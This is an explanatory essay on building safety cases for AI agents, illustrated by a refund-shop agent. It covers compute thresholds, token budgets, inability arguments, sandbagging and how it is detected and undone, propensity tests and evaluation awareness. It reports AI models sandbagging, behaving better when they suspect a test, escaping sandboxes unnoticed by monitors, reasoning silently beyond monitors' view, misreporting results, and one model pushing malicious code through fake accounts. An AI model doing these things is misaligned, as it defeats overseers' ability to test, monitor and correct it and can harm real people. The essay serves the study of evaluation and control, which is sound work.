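The guarantee holds only if the true theory is on the list from the start. All three of the shop's theories assume that the rate of fraud stays the same. Suppose a gang of fraudsters waits until the guardrail begins to approve these requests, then sends 50 false claims for $200 in an hour, before employees have investigated any of them. The guardrail puts the chance of fraud at 1% for every claim when the real figure is 100%, so the shop pays them all. No weaker version of the guarantee covers this case, because the true theory isn't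 on the list.

The shop could add theories in which fraud rises suddenly, but it would have to think of them first. A longer list gives each theory a smaller starting probability, so the cutoff has to be lower and alarming theories take longer to drop out. With enough alarming theories on the list, the guardrail may never approve anything. The shop would also need a precise definition of harm that every theory can use. For a rich set of theories, no computer could do the calculation exactly, and the shop would need separate evidence that an approximation doesn't understate the danger.

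*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique that the discussion forum LessWrong rejected under its rule against AI-written posts, calls the argument circular. It argues that knowing the true theory is on the list already requires the adequate picture of the world that the guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary. The objection is strong for an agent that can do almost anything, but overstated for narrow tasks. A casino knows every possible result of a roulette wheel without knowing whether the wheel is biased, and could list theories that approximate any bias it might have. The refund shop has a harder problem because fraudsters can invent new methods, but its payment server would still stop the gang at $10,000.

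## Compute limits and tests of what a model cannot do

A payment server that blocks a payment protects the shop however clever the AI agent is. Some harms can't be blocked this way, for instance once a model's weights are public. A developer may then argue that the model can't cause the harm, either because it had too little computing power or because it failed tests of the skills the harm requires.

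### Training compute and the legal thresholds

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

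*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives the two main legal thresholds as 10^25 FLOP in the EU AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, falls between them, and DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10^24, is below both. EU law presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties.

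A compute threshold like this is a reasonable way to choose which models to examine, since a developer can estimate the compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. Using it to bound harm would require showing that no model below the threshold can do the harm, which means knowing the least compute with which anyone could produce the harmful ability. Nobody knows that amount, and the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling.

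### Why less compute now buys the same capability

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in a year. The same fall would take more than three years at the low end of Ho's range and about seven months at the high end. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a 60-fold fall per year using one way of weighting the data.

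These estimates are uncertain. Those Ho collected range from 1.1 to 300 times a year, partly because developers often don't publish how much compute they used. Much of the improvement may come from better training data rather than better algorithms, and some of it may help only large developers. In one comparison, the transformer design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in small training runs, but 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. If that pattern is general, people with little compute gain less than average.

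A fixed compute threshold covers less every year. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments would have to keep lowering it, and that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

A small model can also learn from a large one, a method called distillation. Ho cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities using 3% of its training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Someone who adds a dangerous skill to a published model may therefore add almost nothing to the model's total training compute. The same paper quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

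Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does when people use it. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it reasons at length or makes many attempts. None of the threshold rules it reviews imposes a duty based on this run-time compute. Newer models also don't always use more training compute than older ones. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model.

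For the refund shop, the thresholds are almost irrelevant. A model far below 10^25 FLOP can send $200 to a fraudster.

### Budgets for tokens, steps and time

An operator can also limit compute at run time by capping the tokens, steps, time or money an agent may use on each task. A step is one cycle in which the agent observes its surroundings and acts. Tests of agents on ordinary computer tasks commonly allow 15, 50 or 100 steps, and *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) used all three limits.

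A cap on an agent's tokens has to be enforced in software, not just stated in its instructions. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent limited to writing 115,000 tokens passed 1 of 8 runs on two construction tasks. The researchers then doubled the real budget but left the old figure in the instructions, and the agent passed 4 of 4. The samples are small, but only the enforced budget seems to have mattered.

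A budget sets a firm limit on the computing bill, the length of a run and the number of tool calls. If the shop allows 10 steps a case, the agent can make at most 200,000 tool calls a day, which limits how much it can probe the payment server for weaknesses. But a wrong refund takes only one call, so the step limit doesn't reduce the $4 million the agent could pay out if the limit on total daily refunds failed.

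A token budget also prevents models from completing some long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. One simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. AISI estimates that with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the longest hacking task leading models can complete 80% of the time would take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, that rises to about 14 hours. The pattern varies considerably between tasks, and newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens, so a budget that is too small for a task this year may be enough next year.

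In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the compute budgets on several well-known tests far above the usual levels. They also worked out what the results would be if ten independent runs shared the larger budget and a task counted as solved when any run succeeded.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget | Further gain from splitting it into ten runs |
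|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 2.8 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 18.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 6.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 2.8 points |
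| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 28.3 points |

The gains, averaged over six models, varied widely from model to model, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) found that on harder tasks, extra tokens let an agent refine its first strategy but did not lead it to a better one.

The last column shows that someone can get round a per-run cap by starting more runs. They need a way to recognise a successful run, which is easy in hacking because a break-in either works or doesn't. A tight cap works better on long tasks where each step builds on the last. On FrontierMath, splitting the budget across runs helped only when the total was at least 9 million tokens.

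A token cap on each case is weaker still if an agent can resume work from earlier cases. If the shop allows 20,000 tokens a case and handles 20,000 cases a day, its agent can use 400 million tokens a day, far more than the network attack required. The agent can't normally spend them on one project, because each case starts afresh. But McFadyen and colleagues kept long runs going by replacing earlier work with a summary, and an agent could do something similar across cases if it could leave notes for the next copy. OpenAI's escaped agents shared discoveries through their message board in a similar way. The shop's rule that every case starts with an empty memory therefore helps keep the token limit effective as well as protecting customers' data, provided that the agent can't read the notes on other cases.

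The shop's budget limits only the shop's agent. Anyone else with access to the same model can set a larger budget, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that a run with a limit of 50 million tokens costs about $10 on average. A developer who wants to argue that the model itself is incapable of causing a harm has to test the model.

### The inability argument

Until recently, most developers' safety claims were inability arguments, whether or not they used the name. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out the full reasoning for cyberattacks. Their template, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and AISI, has four steps:

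1. Risk model. The developer describes who might attack, how, and what the target is. One example is a technically minded person with no security training who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer concentrates on the easiest harmful scenarios, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
2. Proxy tasks. Nobody can test the model on a real power grid, so the developer chooses exercises that call for similar skills. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. The developer also sets a score that would be worrying, ideally by measuring how well people at different skill levels do.
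3. Test results. The model attempts the exercises, alone or with a person's help, and scores below the threshold. The developer adds evidence that the testers drew out everything the model could do.
4. Conclusion. The model can't raise the untrained attacker to the level of a security apprentice, so it poses no unacceptable risk of this kind.

This reasoning covers only known kinds of attack. For new kinds, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, a promise to revise the argument, and a plan for taking the model offline quickly. Even an inability argument therefore depends partly on what the developer does after release. Taking the model offline also doesn't work once other people have downloaded the weights.

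Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, calculated that if a developer has 95% confidence in each part of a seven-part fragment of the template, confidence in the whole fragment is only 70%. To reach 95% for the whole, the developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each part. The calculation assumes that the parts are independent and all necessary, so separate lines of evidence for the same claim could raise confidence in the whole.

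The refund shop could argue in this way that its agent cannot hack the payment server. In the risk model, a fraudster takes control of the agent's output and uses it to raise the daily total. The proxy tasks might be 100 copies of the server with planted flaws.

### Where the argument can break

If the planted flaws are harder to find than the real ones, an agent could fail the test and still be able to break into the server. If they are easier, a harmless agent may look dangerous, which wastes effort but loses no money. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators may have an incentive to pick tasks the model does badly on, since a low score lets the release go ahead. They suggest that outsiders review the choice of tasks.

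Weak elicitation is probably the most common problem. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full capability through better prompts, tools, larger budgets and fine-tuning. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, and the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions with a correct answer rose by 17 percentage points over the first attempt. The gain was 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right and 9 points when they did not. On software repairs, the average gain was 14 points. The method was deliberately simple, so a determined attacker might do better.

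Newer models gain more from a large token budget, so a test with a fixed budget misses more of what they can do as models improve. In AISI's data, hacking ability grew about 60% faster over the past year when measured with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

Goemans and colleagues recommend that testers improve their prompts and tools until further work yields little, and keep records for an independent reviewer. Fine-tuning gives stronger evidence of what a model cannot do, but a hostile government might have better training data than the testers, such as a private collection of software flaws.

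Somebody may also add tools after the test. An outsider can build an agent around a model that developers tested only in conversation, and the agent may be able to do things that neither the model nor the outsider could do alone. At the refund shop, tests might show that the agent can't forge a photo of a broken kettle, but that finding no longer applies once somebody gives the agent an image editor.

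### Deliberate underperformance

A model may also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether experts could detect it. One team trained five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless a password appeared. A second team had 160 person-hours to find those two by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and looking for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three normal models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, still worse than guessing.

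The first team had planned for this. It trained the sandbaggers to copy a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked natural, and it gave the honest models odd habits, such as double negatives, to attract suspicion.

Removing the underperformance was much easier than detecting it. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the test restored both sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging. This hardly matters for an inability argument, because the developer only needs the model's best score. But training on a different test did not work, so the developer needs at least one correct solution to the dangerous task itself. Taylor and colleagues also caution that models with an artificial password may be easier to restore than models that underperform for their own reasons.

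In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) restored hidden ability without any training. In their account, the neural network's early layers record a signal to answer badly, and a later layer uses that signal to determine the answer. They compared the network's internal activity when it answered honestly and when it underperformed, then reset the signal to its honest value at one layer. The edit fails if it is made too early, because it gets overwritten, or too late, because the answer is already determined.

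The edit worked in 28 of 33 runs on three small models, and the median recovery was 96% of the lost accuracy. It failed completely on models trained in a way that disrupts many layers at once, but a second technique that replays stored traces of the password worked on those. These results are encouraging, but they do not yet provide a general test, because an auditor who suspects a real model may have no password and no honest answers to compare.

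*Exploration Hacking* (2026) points out that the safety case is stronger if a dangerous ability fails to appear even after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. However, a model that recognises the purpose of the training might avoid the successful attempts that would earn the reward, so even this training may not settle whether the model could develop the ability.

There is little evidence so far that models sandbag unprompted. AISI searched its past test runs for overt signs of sandbagging and found none, although some models had avoided a task without openly refusing. Its December 2025 trends report concluded that models can underperform strategically when told to but had not been seen trying to do so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). A search for overt signs is fairly weak evidence, given how badly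 the experts did in the auditing game.

### Safety margins

Developers can allow for weak elicitation by setting the score that counts as worrying well below the level at which they expect real danger. Goemans and colleagues recommend such a margin to account for improvements that outsiders keep secret and for attackers with better training data. It is much less clear how wide the margin should be.

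Suppose the refund agent gets 2 million tokens for each copy of the server and breaks into 5% of them, and the shop thinks 40% would be dangerous, which leaves a margin of 35 percentage points. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same number of points. It gives the example of a model that goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If that trend continued, the agent would reach 40% at around 180 million tokens. AISI's most expensive run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost less than $60, so an attempt with enough tokens to close the margin would cost roughly $200.

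It makes more sense to test with the budget a real attacker could have, and leave a margin for what the testers may have missed. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the result is only a lower limit on what the model can do. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* adds that confidence should fall as scores approach the threshold, because doubts about the tasks, the threshold and the model's honesty then matter more.

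### How much room is left

The leading models are now so good at hacking that it is hard to argue they are incapable of serious harm. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when the model was released in September, confirmed that Astra had reached it. OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards, and its case for the model rests on control and on how the model behaves.

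Evaluators are also running out of tests hard enough to show how far a model's ability extends. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its suite of narrow hacking exercises, even with only 2.5 million tokens.

For biological and chemical weapons, published assessments still leave models more room below the highest threshold. Anthropic sets one threshold for help with known weapons and a second for help with new ones. According to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk*, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had crossed the first but not the second, and applied protections for both anyway. The article argues that gaps in measurement push decisions toward "not crossed". Anthropic also found that the later Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise that a new weapon requires. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination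 in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, notes that this finding depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Such evaluations are slow to repeat for each new model.

Anthropic still makes an inability argument about automated AI research. Its system card for Claude Opus 5 states that the model is not close to substituting for the company's researchers and engineers. But *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that a model Anthropic uses only internally scored much higher on a test of this ability than Mythos Preview, which scored 54.8%.

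Developers also argue that a model lacks dangerous abilities by comparing it with larger models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says that the model does not extend the company's capability frontier, since larger models can already do more. This comparison saves a lot of testing, but it supports a claim that the new model lacks a dangerous ability only if the larger model lacked it too. It also doesn't show how the new model tends to behave. Anthropic rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

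Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has relied less on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview system card. That seems sensible when a threshold is hard to measure, but an overall judgment is harder to refute than a claim that the model cannot do a particular thing.

Inability claims will still matter as parts of other arguments. AISI expects that a case built on safeguards will usually have to claim that the model can't do certain things. The refund shop's cap, for example, assumes that the agent can't break into the payment server. With a model like Astra, the shop couldn't support that assumption by pointing to a lack of hacking skill, and would need isolation and proofs about the server's code. Checking an order and paying $40 for a broken kettle doesn't require the ability to find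 unknown flaws in well-defended systems, so the shop could also choose a weaker model without that ability, which would leave it less to prove.

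## Measuring what a model tends to do

The agent will be able to pay a fraudster whichever model the refund shop chooses. The shop claims that the agent will pay a wrong refund in fewer than 1 in 4,000 cases, and it can support that claim only by watching what the agent does when the agent has a choice.

### Designing a tendency test

The shop needs to measure a behaviour that somebody can recognise in a log, such as paying a refund that the order record rules out. "Trusts customers too much" is hard to score. The shop also needs to score the opposite error, refusing valid refunds, because otherwise an agent that refused every customer would get a perfect score.

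The shop next writes the test situations. In one, a customer says a kettle arrived broken, but the record shows that the shop has already refunded it. The agent can pay again or pass the case to an employee, and both options have to work in the test. If the agent can't reach an employee, it may make a wrong payment only because it has no other way to finish the job. The shop also writes a second version of each case, with the same message but a record that supports it, to catch an agent that turns away honest customers.

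The shop then tests each false claim in several versions: a plain request, one with a threat of a bad review, and one with a forged order from a manager to clear the queue by five o'clock. If only one detail changes between versions, the shop can attribute a difference in the failure rate to that detail.

The shop should decide what counts as a failure before it sees any results. Suppose the agent requests a refund it shouldn't, and the server rejects it because the day's refund budget has run out. The shop loses no money, but a tendency test should still count the request as a failure because the agent chose to issue the refund.

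Grading takes some judgment. When AISI counted cheating in its own tests, it revised its automated grader several times and checked it against cheating that people had found by hand, but still reported the results as lower bounds. Human graders make mistakes too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) first thought that a grader had wrongly flagged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating, because the model's account of its work looked honest, but the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

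Models vary from run to run, so the shop repeats each situation. If it runs 200 false claims five times each and finds 10 wrong payments, the rate is 1%, but the uncertainty depends on how the failures are spread across situations. Ten failures in ten different situations give a 95% interval of roughly 0.4% to 1.6%. If the model instead failed all five runs of two situations, the interval is 0% to 2.5%, because the shop has found only two weak spots. Both intervals come from redrawing the 200 situations at random many times and recalculating the rate. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a coding model, gives intervals of this type and cautions that they combine the uncertainty from having a limited number of questions with the variation between answers to the same question.

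A test usually contains far more difficult cases than ordinary business does, so the shop has to weight the results by how often it expects each kind:

| Version of the false claim | Failure rate in the test | Expected cases a day | Expected wrong refunds a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.2% | 300 | 0.6 |
| Threat of a bad review | 1% | 90 | 0.9 |
| Forged order from a manager | 5% | 10 | 0.5 |

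That makes two wrong refunds in 20,000 cases, or 1 in 10,000, which meets the target. But if fraudsters learn that forged orders work and send 100 a day in place of plain requests, the total rises to about 6.3 wrong refunds and the shop misses its target, even though the agent hasn't changed.

### PropensityBench

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of design to much more serious harms. They tested 12 models in 979 scenarios about hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems that copy themselves or gather resources. Language models wrote the scenarios, and 54 human reviewers helped remove incoherent ones.

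In each scenario an agent has a job and two tools that could finish it. The instructions forbid one of the tools and explain what damage it would do. Both tools are simulated, so a model needs no real hacking skill to choose the harmful one. A run goes as follows:

1. The agent gathers information and calls the safe tool.
2. The safe tool returns an error, and the agent learns that the fault is not its own.
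3. If the agent doesn't turn to the harmful tool, a message adds pressure. There are 12 such messages, each stronger than the last, and the senders rise from automated notices to executives.
4. The run ends when the agent uses the harmful tool or the messages run out, after at most 156 turns.

Each scenario runs with six kinds of pressure: deadlines, financial losses, scarce resources, threats to the agent's own survival, offers of more power, and weak oversight. Weak oversight here means telling the agent that hardly anyone will check its actions. The paper calls this "evaluation awareness", but it is different from the agent recognising a test.

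A model's score is the share of scenarios in which it uses the harmful tool at any point. The average was 18.6% before any pressure and 46.9% by the end. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest final score, 10.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 79.0%. Giving the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name raised the average to 64.2%. OpenAI's o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the warning about the tool's consequences stayed the same. A test in which every harmful option looks harmful may therefore make a model seem considerably safer than it is.

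These numbers don't estimate how often agents break the rule in ordinary use, because the safe tool never works and the only way to finish is to break the rule. The increase from 18.6% to 46.9% also combines the effect of pressure with the effect of more chances to fail, since an agent that gets through all 12 messages has had 13 rounds in which to fail instead of one. A comparison group that received 12 neutral reminders would separate the two effects. The results are more useful for comparing models under identical conditions, though the models tested are now old.

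Sehwag and colleagues conclude that tendency is largely separate from capability. The correlation between a model's score and its ranking on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was only about 0.10. With 12 models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about -0.5 to 0.6, which rules out a very strong link but not a moderate one. Individual models are better evidence for the conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were both leading models of their time, but their scores were very far apart.

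The shop could choose a weaker model that can't break into the payment server, but it can't assume that such a model will also behave better. Qwen 3 8B, one of the smallest models in the study, used the forbidden tool in 57.8% of scenarios before anyone put it under pressure.

### A formula for too much and too little

PropensityBench treats less of the behaviour as always better, which suits forbidden tools but not an agent's trust in customers. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues propose a formula for tendencies that can fail in both directions:

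P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − L)) × σ(a(U − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the model's tendency, and L and U are the lower and upper limits of the band in which the task goes well. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the first σ is small when the model has too little of the tendency, and the second is small when it has too much. The number a sets how sharply success falls off at the limits, and A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1 in the middle of the band. If there is no upper limit, the second σ equals 1 and the expression becomes a standard formula for capability.

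Suppose trust runs from -3 to 3 and a refund case has a band from -1 to 1. With the paper's adjustment for narrow bands and a basic sharpness of 1, an agent with a trust of 0 is certain to handle the case correctly. The chance falls to 57% at 1 and 7% at 2. It is also 7% at -2, where the agent is too suspicious.

To measure θ, a language model estimates each test question's band using a written scale. The model under test answers the questions, and a program finds the value of θ that makes that pattern of right and wrong answers most likely. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did this for 12 models and four fairly mild tendencies: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, sociability, and a readiness to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge. They also instructed the models to lean one way or the other. In most cases the measured value closely matched the instruction, but GPT-4o and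 one other model only partly followed instructions about sociability. The shop could use the same method to check whether telling its agent to be more sceptical has worked.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then trained a program to predict which questions a model would get right. On unfamiliar benchmarks, it did better when it was given each question's tendency bands as well as the capabilities the question required. The gain was 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and it appeared for 10 of 12 models. There was no significant gain on benchmarks that were partly in the program's training data. A gain this small wouldn't change many decisions, but they expect tendencies to matter more for agents on long tasks.

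### Asking a model what it would do

Describing a situation and asking the model how it would act takes much less effort than testing it in that situation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that such questionnaires can predict behaviour only if two assumptions hold. What a model writes about a situation has to match what an agent built on that model would do there, and its behaviour in the sampled situations has to carry over to others.

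They focus on whether a model's actions match its words. In one of their examples, a model reads in a questionnaire that the company will replace it tomorrow, and has to say whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent would have to find that news in an email, among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy, and nobody would offer it the option of copying itself. It would also have to plan and act over many steps. Drawing on psychology, they argue that a test can't be valid unless it is reliable, and that models often change their answers when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. They also cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in conversation but carried them out as agents.

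PropensityBench provides a partial check, because its models both answered questions and acted in the same scenarios. The models said the rules forbade the harmful tool more than 99% of the time they were asked, yet on average they used it in 46.9% of scenarios. This only partly supports the critique, because knowing a rule is different from predicting that one will follow it.

Evidence from AISI's July incident supports the same conclusion. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a public project. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results for other companies' models.

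A stricter test would ask the agent what it would do in 200 refund cases and then run it through the same 200. Its answers might understate the failure rate but still correctly identify the most difficult cases, and a questionnaire would then be useful for choosing situations for the real test. Although any bad answer is worth following up, good answers prove little about what the agent will do and couldn't support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 4,000.

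### How testers detect evaluation awareness

Even when testers act out the cases, the agent may work out that the customers are invented. Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests.

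Many testers read the reasoning a model writes before it acts and count the runs in which it mentions a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports rates of 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. The rate for Chinese models rose from almost zero to nearly that of American models within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026). *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this finding to the lab Neo Research and names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

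These counts miss any suspicion that a model doesn't write down, and models are getting better at thinking without writing. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The best earlier model solved problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, although AISI gives no figure for how often they do this in real use. A falling count could therefore mean that models suspect less or that they write down less of what they suspect.

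Researchers can also look inside the network. Hobbhahn describes tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, which suggests that suspicion of being tested had caused some of its good behaviour.

The easiest experiment is to change what the model knows. peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. When peralice added one line telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the share of runs in which it took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task over a few days, and peralice calls the results tentative.

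### Why awareness can mislead in either direction

Models can behave worse in safety tests than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models at OpenAI in safety tests and in similar real use, where the agents met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in the tests.

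This probably happened because the models misidentified the purpose of the tests. The gaps were largest in the models that most often wrote down an incorrect purpose. A model may push past a warning if it mistakes a test of restraint for a test of persistence. Telling the agents that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the correct purpose raised their success rate substantially, and telling them a false one lowered it.

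This fits the Fable result better than it first appears to, because the line that peralice added mentioned a test of behaviour and so also hinted at the test's purpose. The two experiments used different companies' models, but both suggest that a tester should ask whether a model suspects a test and what it thinks the test is measuring.

A model that misbehaves because it thinks nothing is real can still do damage. In the recreated incident, Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated, although the people in the original July incident were real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it believes it is in a simulation.

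The effect on a measured rate is easy to write down. Let s be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, r₁ its failure rate in those runs and r₀ its failure rate in the others. The test measures

s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₀.

A model should have less reason for suspicion in real use, so the number that matters is closer to r₀. The test result is also close to r₀ when s is small, but it gives almost no information about r₀ when s is near 1.

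### Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 after tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of runs, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation. 凤凰网 also reports this figure.

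AISI and Anthropic ran different tests, and considering a possibility is weaker than believing it. But suppose that s was also 96% in Anthropic's test. The overall rate of 3.1% would then be consistent with very different values of r₀, the rate without suspicion. If suspicion made no difference, r₀ would be 3.1%. If the model misbehaved only when it thought that nothing was real, r₀ would be zero. If it misused access only when it suspected nothing, all the failures would come from the remaining 4% of runs, and r₀ would be 3.1 ÷ 4, or about 78%.

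Some evidence suggests the improvement is partly real. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% on the same test while voicing suspicion less often than Mythos 5.2, so a low rate doesn't seem to require constant suspicion. But Anthropic says the suspicion makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI had already disagreed in October about whether training or awareness of tests explained why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. Separate failure rates for runs with and without signs of suspicion would help settle this, though 4% of 1,000 runs is only 40.

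Another AISI result is easy to confuse with the 3.1%. AISI asked models to escape from a weak simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions. Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of runs. Of its attempts, 45% succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The 45% mainly measures what the model can do when told to try, so it is consistent with the model rarely trying on its own. But the higher success rate makes it more dangerous to misjudge how often the model would try. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, say that some of the properties that help monitors catch a model are weakening faster than AISI expected.

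### More realistic tests

One remedy is to remove the clues that a scenario is a test. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests AISI developed to imitate the work of models inside AI companies. However, it is hard to invent convincing files and colleagues, and testers must make fewer mistakes as models get better at spotting them.

Testers can also reuse real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes taking recent conversations with an existing model, removing details that identify the users, and having a new model answer in the old model's place before release. The questions come from people who wanted answers, so they contain no signs of having been written as a test. They also occur in roughly the proportions of real use, so testers have less need to guess how much weight to give each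 kind of question.

Outsiders rarely have access to such records, so OpenAI also tried the method on about 100,000 public conversations. Five of its models wrote new final replies, and another model graded them for 19 kinds of bad behaviour. The researchers then compared the rates of bad behaviour with their best estimates from actual use. They warn that older public conversations may not reveal current failures because people now use AI differently.

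The refund shop could replay last month's 600,000 cases with a payment tool that only records what the agent requests. This would work well for the agent's first decision. After that, the customer's recorded messages are replies to the old agent. If the new agent asks for a photo that the old one never requested, the record won't contain one, and inventing one brings back the problem of realism. A replay also includes only the frauds that people tried last month.

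*The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* raises a more basic objection. Every way of estimating a model's awareness of tests, including measuring its internal activity, needs data from real deployment to confirm that it works. A test has to be safe, whereas deployment may give the model a real opportunity to do harm, and a capable model could look for that difference. The better test therefore narrows the gap between testing and deployment without closing it, and nobody can collect the missing data on a catastrophic harm by letting it happen. For wrong refunds, the shop can run a small trial with real customers and real money, since each mistake costs at most $200.

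### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

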